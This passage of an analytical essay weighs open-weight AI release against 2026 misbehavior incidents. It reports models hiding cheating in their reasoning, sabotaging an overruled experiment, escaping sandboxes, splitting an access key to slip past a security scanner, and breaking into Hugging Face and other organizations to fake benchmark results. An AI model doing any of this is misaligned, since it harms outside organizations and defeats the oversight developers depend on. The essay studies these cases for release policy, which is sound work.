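Some arithmetic shows how this would look to someone who relied on the reasoning. Suppose the model cheated 1,000 times in some early period and that cheating rose in line with the signs of it, to 1,260. The number of cheats it mentioned would fall from 888 to about 801, while the number it didn't mention would rise from 112 to about 459. The developer would see a 10 percent improvement when the model was in fact cheating more than before, and hidden cheating had quadrupled. (The fall in mentioned cheats is smaller than 61 percent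 because that figure counts words, and a model can mention a cheat more briefly.)

In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, but Google compared only two runs and inferred the cheating from features of the solutions.

Reasoning can also become misleading without such pressure. Golechha and colleagues saw Olmo models work through a problem honestly in their reasoning and then submit a cheat. This happened more often when the team used a common training setting that keeps a model close to its original behavior, but the comparison is based on very few runs.

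A developer that reports fewer incidents after a repair should say how it counted them. The number of unauthorized connections or altered test files is much better evidence than the number of times a model admitted to misbehaving. The firewall that caught the ROME incident recorded traffic, so it would have caught the incident whatever the agent wrote.

### Passing a trait to another model

Developers sometimes publish a different model from the one that misbehaved. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which a later section covers, is a distilled model, and ROME learned partly from recordings of Claude and Qwen3-Coder. If the teacher had a fault, the developer needs to know whether the student has it too.

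Deleting bad examples from a teacher model's outputs may not be enough to keep a student model from learning the teacher's bad behavior. Cloud and colleagues suggested this in 2025, when they reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal.

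Nief and colleagues found the effect to be real but fragile. It depended on a cheap method of fine-tuning called LoRA. Instead of changing a table of original weights *W*₀, LoRA leaves it fixed and learns a small correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *B* and *A* are two narrow tables of numbers whose product is the correction, *α* sets the correction's size, and *r*, the rank, limits how complex it can be. The team tried to pass on a liking for wolves to the student, a Qwen model that mentioned wolves 8.9 percent of the time before training. After training, it mentioned them 20.8 percent of the time at rank 8, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 22.0 percent at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the team updated all the weights instead of using LoRA.

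The effect also depended on the wording of the prompt. The team had trained the student with a standard opening instruction that it was Qwen, a helpful assistant. When they left that instruction out of the test, the figure fell from 50.4 percent to 12.9 percent. When the instruction called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the student mentioned wolves up to 97.9 percent of the time. Some animals never transferred, and the method failed altogether with Meta's Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using an OpenAI fine-tuning service whose method is not public.

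Hidden transfer is a smaller worry for most releases than it first appeared, particularly if the developer updates all of the student's weights. These experiments also tested whether a favorite animal transfers, and a habit of opening network connections may not pass through lists of numbers at all.

Faults visible in the training examples pass between models much more easily, even when the models come from different companies. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers written by Qwen3-32B, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6 percent of the time when given the instruction used in training. That was nearly double the rate after training on its own false answers. A developer whose teacher model misbehaved should find the bad episodes in the recordings and remove them, since diluting them with good ones may leave a fault that appears only with a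 particular cue. The developer should also test the student on the tasks where the teacher misbehaved.

### Whether a repair survives other people's training

Even if a repair works, users of open weights can undo it by training the model further. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can remove any model's safeguards. Developers can at most make this slow and expensive, and so far they have done neither. The researchers estimate that an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against a model that resists thousands of training steps.

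In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) said that the best methods applied after pretraining resist a few dozen to perhaps a couple of hundred steps of fine-tuning, fewer than the several hundred mentioned earlier. A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually after a small batch of examples. Dubiński and colleagues' attempted repair used 10,000 chat examples in batches of four, which took 2,500 steps, so even a modest fine-tuning job can run more than ten times longer than these methods resist. More recently, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examined five defenses and found that leading ones remain brittle.

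Removing dangerous material from the pretraining data works better. Casper reported that filtering out knowledge of biological hazards made a model about ten times more resistant than earlier methods did. But filtering won't help with most development incidents. Casper and colleagues found that it gives lasting protection against knowledge of whole scientific fields, but not against simpler tendencies such as toxicity or a readiness to answer harmful requests. Staying inside a sandbox is also a tendency, and it's hard to see what text a developer could delete to produce it.

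A malicious user can train a bad tendency into a model anyway, so whether a repair lasts matters mostly for honest users who fine-tune the model on their own documents or code. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests of tamper resistance, notes that even harmless fine-tuning can destabilize safeguards, and that developers often evaluate only the original model.

Most of this research measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Repairs to agentic behavior seem likely to be equally fragile, since developers add both refusals and these repairs late in training by similar methods, but this is less certain. A developer could check before release by fine-tuning the repaired model on ordinary data and rerunning the tasks that caused the incident. This would take less work than a full adversarial study like the one OpenAI did for gpt-oss, which a later section describes.

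### What to infer from one incident

An incident can come from the situation more than from the model. A good way to check is to put other models in the same situation, as Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) did in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They simulated an AI laboratory where a model working as a research agent had objected to an experiment and been overruled. They ran the scenario 20 times with each of twelve models.

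Ten of the models openly blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs each. Since models from several companies did this, the scenario probably prompts this behavior. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the experiment in 11 runs, while Kimi K2.6 took one hidden action and the other ten models took none in 200 runs. This suggests that the secret sabotage comes from something particular to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

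The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a different version might have elicited sabotage from a different model. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test. With only 20 runs, a model that sabotages 14 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of showing no sabotage.

The decision in the first section depended on *p*, the chance that the published model has a serious fault. Let *L* be the probability of seeing such an incident if the finished weights have the fault, divided by the probability of seeing it if they don't. Then

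*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = *L* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

where *p*′ is the chance after the incident. The invented example had *p* rise from 5 to 20 percent, which requires *L* to be 4.75. To reach the 10 percent threshold at which open release stopped being worthwhile, an *L* of about 2.1 is enough. An incident therefore doesn't have to be strong evidence to change a decision that was already fairly close.

If models that have behaved well in use do the same thing in the same environment, *L* is close to 1 and the incident should change little. *L* is higher if only this model does it, if it does it repeatedly, and if it keeps doing it after the developer closes the loophole or rewrites the task. Lynch and colleagues also ask whether the model made an ordinary mistake or recognized the conflict and went ahead anyway. ROME's developers published almost none of this information, so outsiders can't tell whether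 *L* was closer to 1 or to 10.

It also matters whether the incident happened in testing or in training. A test doesn't change the weights, so if a badly built test provoked the behavior, the developer can fix the test and run it again. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If the model was rewarded thousands of times for using a loophole before anyone noticed, closing the loophole fixes the environment but doesn't undo what the model learned. The developer then has to run the finished model on the original tasks with the loophole reopened and count how often the model exploits it.

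## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: what a developer can do when it keeps the weights

OpenAI ran a check like this in the summer of 2026, after its models broke into another company's computers. Because it had kept the weights of its leading models, it could also shut down one model, keep selling another behind its usual safeguards, and hold back a third.

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skill on a benchmark called ExploitGym. To cheat on the benchmark, agents running on two of the models escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosted ROME. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and left off the filters it applies to customers' requests. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on public sale, and the other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research prototype.

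### Six weeks of disclosure

Hugging Face gave the first public account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. At that point it knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. OpenAI didn't know either. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and connected the attack with its tests only on July 20, after a security alert.

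OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack in a post on July 21, which named GPT-5.6 Sol and called the other model "an even more capable pre-release model." "Pre-release" suggested that this model, which led the attack, was on its way to customers, but on July 28 OpenAI added that it was a research prototype the company had never meant to release. OpenAI also reported that the agents had used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on other services. On July 29 it announced that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, would examine the models' behavior.

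Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, collected the early complaints. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted far more detail and wanted companies to reveal how they use AI internally before release. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, asked for a transcript and asked whether the main agent knew what its helpers were doing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood posted 13 points to investigate, including whether the two models had colluded.

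OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, the same day METR and Redwood published theirs, and the reports answered many of these questions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the benchmark's answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so they could make those answers look honestly earned.

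In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Forlini pointed out that OpenAI had left out the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how hard the instructions pushed them. Forlini also noted the absence of the messages the agents had sent each other, although OpenAI printed several in a blog post that day.

OpenAI chose the dates that the independent investigation covered and could remove non-public information, though the investigators wrote that they had noted any omission important to their conclusions. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes or the earlier incidents in training. Outsiders therefore have an independent assessment of what the agents did but not of whether the fixes work, which matters more for a decision to release a model.

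### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI could have stopped these models at any time, but it didn't for weeks after staff first noticed misbehavior. According to OpenAI's technical report, one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On July 5 other staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They repaired it, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. By July 11 the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

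Keeping the weights helps only if the developer notices the misbehavior and someone with the authority to stop the model hears about it. OpenAI had monitoring software that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimated in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI made it by replaying the incident after using what it learned from that incident to improve the software.

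### The prototype and the model already on sale

OpenAI staff connected the attack to the company on July 20. By July 23 OpenAI had shut down the work using the prototype's family of models and locked away their weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. It also encrypted the weights and closed them to researchers. Even though staff had only the company's own machines to search, they found another version from the same family still in use on July 29.

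OpenAI gave up a research tool rather than a product, so the episode doesn't show that a developer would cancel a planned release because of an incident.

OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol because, it said, customers use the model with safeguards that the test had left off. It later built a test to measure the difference those safeguards make, using the hardest ExploitGym tasks. In addition to the secret text the agent has to retrieve in each task, OpenAI planted a similar one in the surrounding infrastructure, which the agent was not supposed to search. Without safeguards and at its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4 percent of runs. OpenAI also reported that using the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. If that reduction applies to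 the same runs, the rate would fall to about half a percent.

The tasks were unusually hard, so neither figure describes everyday use. But the gap between them is close to the difference between a hosted model and a downloaded one, which users can run without the developer's instructions and software.

The test environment accounts for some of the behavior. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of them probably impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, 93 percent were among those 198. OpenAI also traced part of the problem to training. In one of the runs that contributed to the prototype, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed their surroundings, and the training had rewarded some of this behavior.

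### Why OpenAI delayed Astra

OpenAI's next flagship model, Astra, took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but both the attack and Astra's own hacking ability slowed it down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical" hacking ability, a level at which its safety policy requires stronger protections even during development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that after the attack it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems. The pause covered some of Astra's training. OpenAI held back a larger run, meant for later versions of Astra, until August 28.

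OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the Axios report. It had not announced an earlier date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was or how much of it the incident caused. The policy would have required extra safeguards for Astra's hacking ability even if no agent had misbehaved. But the incident did affect what OpenAI protected against. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI treated unauthorized acts by the model itself as a danger alongside malicious customers.

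OpenAI's statement that Astra was not involved also needs a qualification. On July 19, agents running on another internal model from the same family as Astra found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the software service inside OpenAI. OpenAI notes that the two models had different later training, which shapes much of a model's behavior. This is a fair distinction, but misbehavior by a closely related model was still a good reason to test Astra on the same kind of task.

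Many of OpenAI's changes before the release were to the systems around the model. It isolated the computers that run code written by models, encrypted saved copies of Astra, and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. When the monitor raises its most serious alarm, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run it. Astra also had to pass new tests of its behavior before employees could use it widely.

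OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests and respect limits more reliably. When attackers tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Customers' tool-using tasks run under a monitor that can stop them. OpenAI opened the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers first and planned to include a wider group of security defenders later.

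### The incident in Astra's safety report

OpenAI published its safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the day it released Astra. While ROME's developers left their own agent's incident out of its model card, OpenAI's card discusses an incident that Astra didn't cause. OpenAI says it responded by tightening its training and testing controls and basing new tests on what happened. The card refers readers to the technical report for an account of the incident.

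On the planted-secret test, Astra never attacked the surrounding infrastructure, and it solved 1.3 percent of the tasks honestly. OpenAI wrote that it had not built training tasks to imitate this test, though its training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in general. OpenAI also looked for signs that agents wanted to contact one another, as they had in July. Sol speculated about such contact in 43 percent of sampled runs, and Astra in fewer than 4 percent.

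A similar test by the UK AI Security Institute had a less reassuring result. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave better with real targets. But the institute noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before misbehaving in them.

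The thirtyfold drop suggests that a clear instruction is an easy precaution, which a developer could recommend to people who download a model. It also shows that a perfect score on one test is weak evidence of how a model will do on a slightly different one. Apollo Research examined a nearly final version of Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, the model remarked in about half of its samples that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

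OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehavior than Sol's did, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. Six days after release, OpenAI revised the report to stress that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, says that OpenAI used only three of its tests to compare how often the two models reasoned about being graded.

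Together, the results are good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, but they would be a weak basis for publishing Astra's weights. OpenAI released a model with known faults because it could monitor customers' tasks, stop them, and withdraw the model if necessary. Astra's reasoning has become less visible, which weakens that argument somewhat, even for a closed model.

### A model taken offline and brought back

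The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a separate case. Some employees had been using an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it split an access key into two disguised pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognize it.

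OpenAI withdrew its employees' access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a system that monitors whole sessions and can pause them. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged the acts they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following several weeks.

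The replay tested whether the safeguards would catch the model's misbehavior, and the model still misbehaved. A good monitor may be enough if the model stays on the developer's machines. But a developer that plans to publish the weights needs the model itself to stop misbehaving, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the monitor.

A developer that keeps a model's weights can withdraw the model to prevent further harm, but it can't recall what the model has already sent out. Although OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, other people working on the same benchmark had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

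### Anthropic's break-ins and the restriction of Mythos Preview

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic said it found the evidence after OpenAI's disclosure, so one developer's disclosure may have led another to search its records. Meta reported a similar incident, which the next section covers. The UK AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned acts by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake identities and slip malicious code into an open-source project. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 committed most of these acts and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol committed two.

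Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not pause its work. It argued that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies had similar incidents, and neither was following a published rule that set a specific delay for a specific kind of misbehavior.

Anthropic's best-known restriction came earlier and for a different reason. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, for use in securing their software, because the model was skilled at hacking. Mythos had also escaped a sandbox, but testers had told it to try, so the escape is evidence of ability more than of a tendency to break rules. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software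 flaws, but it was unclear how much the ability to find them had improved.

In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This let Anthropic offer most of the model's abilities while withholding the most dangerous ones.

### Which steps depend on keeping the weights

Several of these responses would have been unavailable if the developer had already published the model:

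| Step | Where a developer took it | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down every copy and lock the weights away | OpenAI's prototype | Impossible |
| Take a model offline, improve it and restore access | OpenAI's long-running model | Impossible, since people can keep the faulty version |
| Monitor users' tasks and stop dangerous ones | Astra | Impossible unless users choose to run a monitor |
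| Reserve hacking features for selected people | Astra, Mythos Preview | Impossible for any ability left in the weights |
| Send risky requests to a weaker model | Claude Fable 5 | Impossible to enforce |
| Delay a release or pause training | Astra | Possible only for later models |
| Publish an account and let outsiders investigate | The Hugging Face break-in | Possible |

A developer that intends to publish weights can still take all of these steps before it does so. It might want to use that time because standard tests can miss faults, as OpenAI's did with its long-running model. Those faults came to light only when employees gave the model long tasks with real tools. A few weeks of similar monitored use, by staff or by customers of a hosted version, could expose such faults in an open-weight model before publication.

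## Meta: a break-in during testing, then open weights

Meta ran its Muse Spark models as a closed service from April 2026 and published the weights of one on October 15, so it had about six months to watch them in use before the release. During that time, a Meta model under test broke into another organization's systems. Meta confirmed the break-in on August 5, and five days later it published the weights of a smaller model distilled from Muse Spark.

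### Two closed releases

Meta had published the weights of its earlier models but withheld those of Muse Spark when it launched the model in April. Fortune (2026) wrote that Muse Spark was, for the moment, mainly an in-house tool that ran Meta's AI assistant.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, rated the model's chemical and biological capability as likely "high" before safeguards. By Meta's definition, this means the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. Meta then used safeguards to bring the risk down to "moderate or lower." It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, deterred users who kept making them, and monitored behavior over longer periods for signs of a serious threat. The report rated the risks from hacking and loss of control as moderate or lower.

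Apollo Research also tested Muse Spark and reported that it recognized it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had seen. Meta then found signs that this awareness had changed the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, but none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. This is fairly reassuring about what the model can do, but less so about how it tends to behave. Muse Spark scored 47.7 percent on a test of whether models take harmful steps in simulated workplaces, for example to avoid being shut down, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

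In May, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the model wasn't suited to open release.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on July 9 and let outside developers build it into their own software, still without giving them the weights. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for hacking either. The model solved 92.9 percent of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, up from 65.4 percent for version 1.0. It did much worse on harder tests, scoring 0.8 percent on ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI's agents had tried to cheat on, compared with 14.8 percent for GPT-5.5. To reduce the risk, Meta again relied on refusals and user monitoring, which it applied to the hosted service.

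The new version seemed to behave much better, with its score on the workplace test falling from 47.7 percent to 1.1 percent. But its score on a test of situational awareness, or how well a model understands its own circumstances, rose from 29.3 to 55.1 percent, so some of the improvement may come from the model recognizing the test.

### The break-in

The journalist Mann broke the news in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reporting that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems during a test with Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. Meta confirmed the main point. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes its statement that the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" after Irregular had misconfigured the test and left the model with internet access.

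*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who referred only to "one of our models." According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1649*, Meta had not publicly confirmed that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 or what it had done inside the company.

Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the same fault in its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and that there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action." Irregular is probably right that the model did not escape. Meta's model apparently already had internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find a way out of their sandbox. The incident is therefore weak evidence that the model could break out of a properly configured sandbox. However, the misconfiguration explains how the model got online, but not why it attacked an organization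 that had no part in the test.

Press reports described the test as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model may have assumed that any machine it could reach was part of the exercise. If so, a programmer using it for ordinary work would be unlikely to see the same behavior. It may instead have recognized that the target was real and attacked it anyway. Its written reasoning might show which happened, but Meta's statement included none of it.

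Anthropic's models had done much the same thing, so the environment probably prompted the behavior. *L*, the strength of the incident as evidence against this particular model, may therefore not be far above 1. *L* would be higher if Irregular had run many other models in that environment and those models had left real targets alone. Neither company said in its August statement whether this had happened.

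The attack's lack of sophistication is less comforting. If the press identified the model correctly, a model that could barely solve ExploitGym's problems still broke into a real organization. Tests on difficult targets measure the most a model can do, but many real systems are easier to attack. With open weights, any number of people could run simple attacks on weak targets without a provider seeing them.

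It would also help to know whether the tested model had its safeguards. Meta describes a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark 1.1 that never went through refusal training. If Irregular tested that version, the incident is better evidence of what downloaded weights could do than of what Meta's customers would see.

### When it happened, and what Meta promised

The August statements don't give a date for the break-in, so it may have happened before or after the July release. If it happened before, Meta began selling access to a model that had already attacked an outside organization, either because it hadn't noticed the attack or because it didn't see it as a reason to wait. If it happened after, Meta could still restrict the hosted model. This uncertainty doesn't affect the two open releases, because Meta knew about the break-in before both.

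Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, quotes Meta's promise of "a full retrospective once we have all the facts." Meta did not appear to have published one by early December. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that the three companies had not been monitoring such tests in real time.

On August 7, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester sent Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, a letter with 18 questions. Many of the answers would have helped someone decide whether to publish the weights. Blunt Rochester (2026) asked how the model in the test differed from the versions sold to the public, whether anyone had told it to stay within the exercise, and whether reduced safeguards had encouraged the behavior. She also asked how likely the same behavior was with ordinary safeguards, when Meta first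 noticed it, and whether any other Meta model had gained unauthorized access to outside systems.

The letter's questions are based on press reports, so they add no evidence about the incident. The letter requested answers by September 7, more than five weeks before Meta published the larger model's weights. None of the questions were about plans for open release, which Meta announced three days after the letter's date.

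### Muse Glimmer

On August 10, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. It also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

Zuckerberg set out the policy behind this in an essay, "The Future is for Everyone." According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, he wants advanced AI to be widely distributed, not controlled by a small group of companies or governments. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him as writing that "it would be a mistake to restrict" open-source AI. One break-in doesn't refute this argument, but Zuckerberg promised to release only "some" models, which leaves Meta to decide which ones are ready.

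The card for the compressed version of Muse Glimmer, Meta's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, doesn't mention the break-in. Meta says there that the model falls outside its safety framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, but the company assessed it anyway. It found Muse Glimmer roughly level with other models of its size on tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It inferred a rating of moderate or lower for hacking and loss of control because Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received that rating.

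The inference is reasonable for hacking skill, but weaker for loss of control, because a less capable model can still be worse behaved. For example, Muse Spark 1.0 is less capable than version 1.1, but Meta found that it did far worse on the workplace test. Meta also chose version 1.0 for the comparison, rather than the version the press had linked to the break-in. The card doesn't specify which version of Muse Spark was the teacher, so readers can't tell whether Muse Glimmer learned from the model that attacked a real organization.

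Meta did train Muse Glimmer to stay within limits, using examples of how to handle permissions and tool boundaries and penalizing violations during reinforcement learning. Meta also says it evaluated "scaffold boundary respect", where the scaffold is the software that runs a model as an agent. This is probably the tendency most relevant to the break-in, but the card gives no score for it and refers readers to a separate report. The card does report that attacks using hostile instructions planted in material the agent reads succeeded 28.4 percent of the time, compared with 25.6 percent for Google's Gemma 4 and 40.3 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3.6.

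In the card, Meta also sensibly advises developers to run their own safety tests, add guardrails, and have a person confirm irreversible actions. Together, these steps give some protection against the kind of behavior seen in the Irregular test. A sentence about the break-in would have given developers a stronger reason to follow this advice, and might also have prompted them to restrict the model's internet access.

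Many more people could have benefited from a warning about Muse Glimmer than from one about ROME. The page for Muse Glimmer's compressed versions shows 136,783 downloads in a month, compared with 62 for ROME. The smallest compressed version is about 17 gigabytes and runs on a single high-end graphics card.

These users can also retrain the model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), published on the day of release, explains how to fine-tune it and estimates that the least demanding method needs one Nvidia H100 processor. The examples are harmless, but people can use the same method to remove the model's refusals. Meta's card reports no tests of Muse Glimmer with its refusals removed.

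### How Meta's framework sets the bar for open release

In April, Meta wrote that its standards applied equally to open models, hosted access and closed models. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which took effect that month, rates a model's risk before safeguards as "moderate or lower," "high" or "critical." Meta may release a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

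Meta had changed this rule in April. The old version said "Do not release" for models with a high rating, and the new one says "Deploy with mitigations." Meta also lowered the bar for a high rating, from models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack to models that could "substantially contribute" to one. More models should therefore get a high rating, but the rating is less of an obstacle to release.

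The required level of risk is the same for open and closed models, but Meta has to test them differently. Before an open release, it must assume that an attacker can retrain the model. It also has to train the model further in the dangerous subject itself, to estimate the most that anyone could get out of it. For hacking, Meta starts with simple exercises and allows the model ten attempts at each. If the model has a chance *q* of solving an exercise on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once is

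1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰

A model that reaches 75 percent in any category of exercise has to take harder tests, and Meta provisionally treats it as high risk until it has taken them. An average success rate of only about 13 percent per attempt is enough to reach that level, so the first stage is easily triggered. The high-risk rating becomes final if the model can, for example, break through a realistic company network without setting off standard defenses.

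These rules for measuring what a model can do are demanding, but the framework is vaguer about how well safeguards must work once an attacker has the weights. In its worked example for biology, a model must refuse or safely answer at least 80 percent of dangerous requests, and at least 40 percent of those that use standard tricks to get around refusals. If a model only just meets the second figure and each attempt is independent, someone who tries five times has only about a 1 percent chance of failing every time (0.4⁵). Only a company hosting the model could notice the repeated attempts and block the account. The framework lets Meta demand more where the way it releases a model adds risk, but it doesn't give a figure for open weights.

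### Whether an incident counts as evidence

Meta's April framework requires it to consider "reported incidents from other relevant models" in its final assessment of a model, so a break-in by Muse Spark 1.1 would be relevant to the release of a later version. Meta must also promptly update a model's safety report if the model is involved in a major incident or moves from closed to open release.

The framework gives incidents no fixed weight, though, and its glossary doesn't define a major incident. Its loss-of-control ratings would also be slow to reflect this kind of misbehavior. They depend mainly on whether a model could speed up AI research beyond Meta's ability to test the results, behave differently under test, or evade monitoring. Meta lists containment failures, such as a model copying out its own weights or acquiring computing power, as an emerging risk, and considers the available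 tests too immature to set a threshold. A model could therefore attack an outside organization and keep its moderate loss-of-control rating.

Meta does set some limits on tendencies. For example, it would accept a score of up to 50 percent on the workplace test, and Muse Spark 1.0 scored 47.7 percent. Such a generous limit is unlikely to stop many releases.

Meta expects loss-of-control risks to be about equally likely with any type of deployment, including internal use, which may be why its framework doesn't treat open weights as a special case here. This reasoning, like the similar reasoning in Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework, doesn't account for how much longer misbehavior can last once the weights are public.

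### Which safeguards still work after a download

Muse Spark 1.1 had a high rating in biology and possibly in hacking, and Meta relied on safeguards to justify releasing it. Several of those safeguards stop working when someone downloads a model:

| Safeguard | On Meta's servers | In the weights as published | After a user retrains the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters around the model | Work | Missing unless the user installs them | Missing unless the user installs them |
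| Monitoring users and deterring repeated misuse | Works | Missing | Missing |
| Trained refusals | Work | Work | Easy to remove |
| Training to respect limits | Works as far as it generalizes | Works as far as it generalizes | May weaken, even by accident |
| Withdrawing or correcting the model | Possible | Impossible for existing copies | Impossible for existing copies |

Meta tested Muse Spark 1.1 in up to three forms, which roughly match these columns: the full service, the model without the surrounding guardrails, and the helpful-only version. Results for the full service are the least informative about an open release. In April, for example, Meta reported that Muse Spark refused 98 percent of requests in a biological misuse test, but it had run that test on the deployed system, and the weights alone might refuse less often.

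Meta has also said that it filtered Muse Spark's pretraining data. The experiments on biological knowledge suggest that filtering is harder to undo than refusals. But Meta presumably rated the model after this filtering, and its biological capability was still rated high. The safeguards that lowered the rating were refusals and monitoring, neither of which would stop a determined person who had the weights.

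### Muse Spark Open

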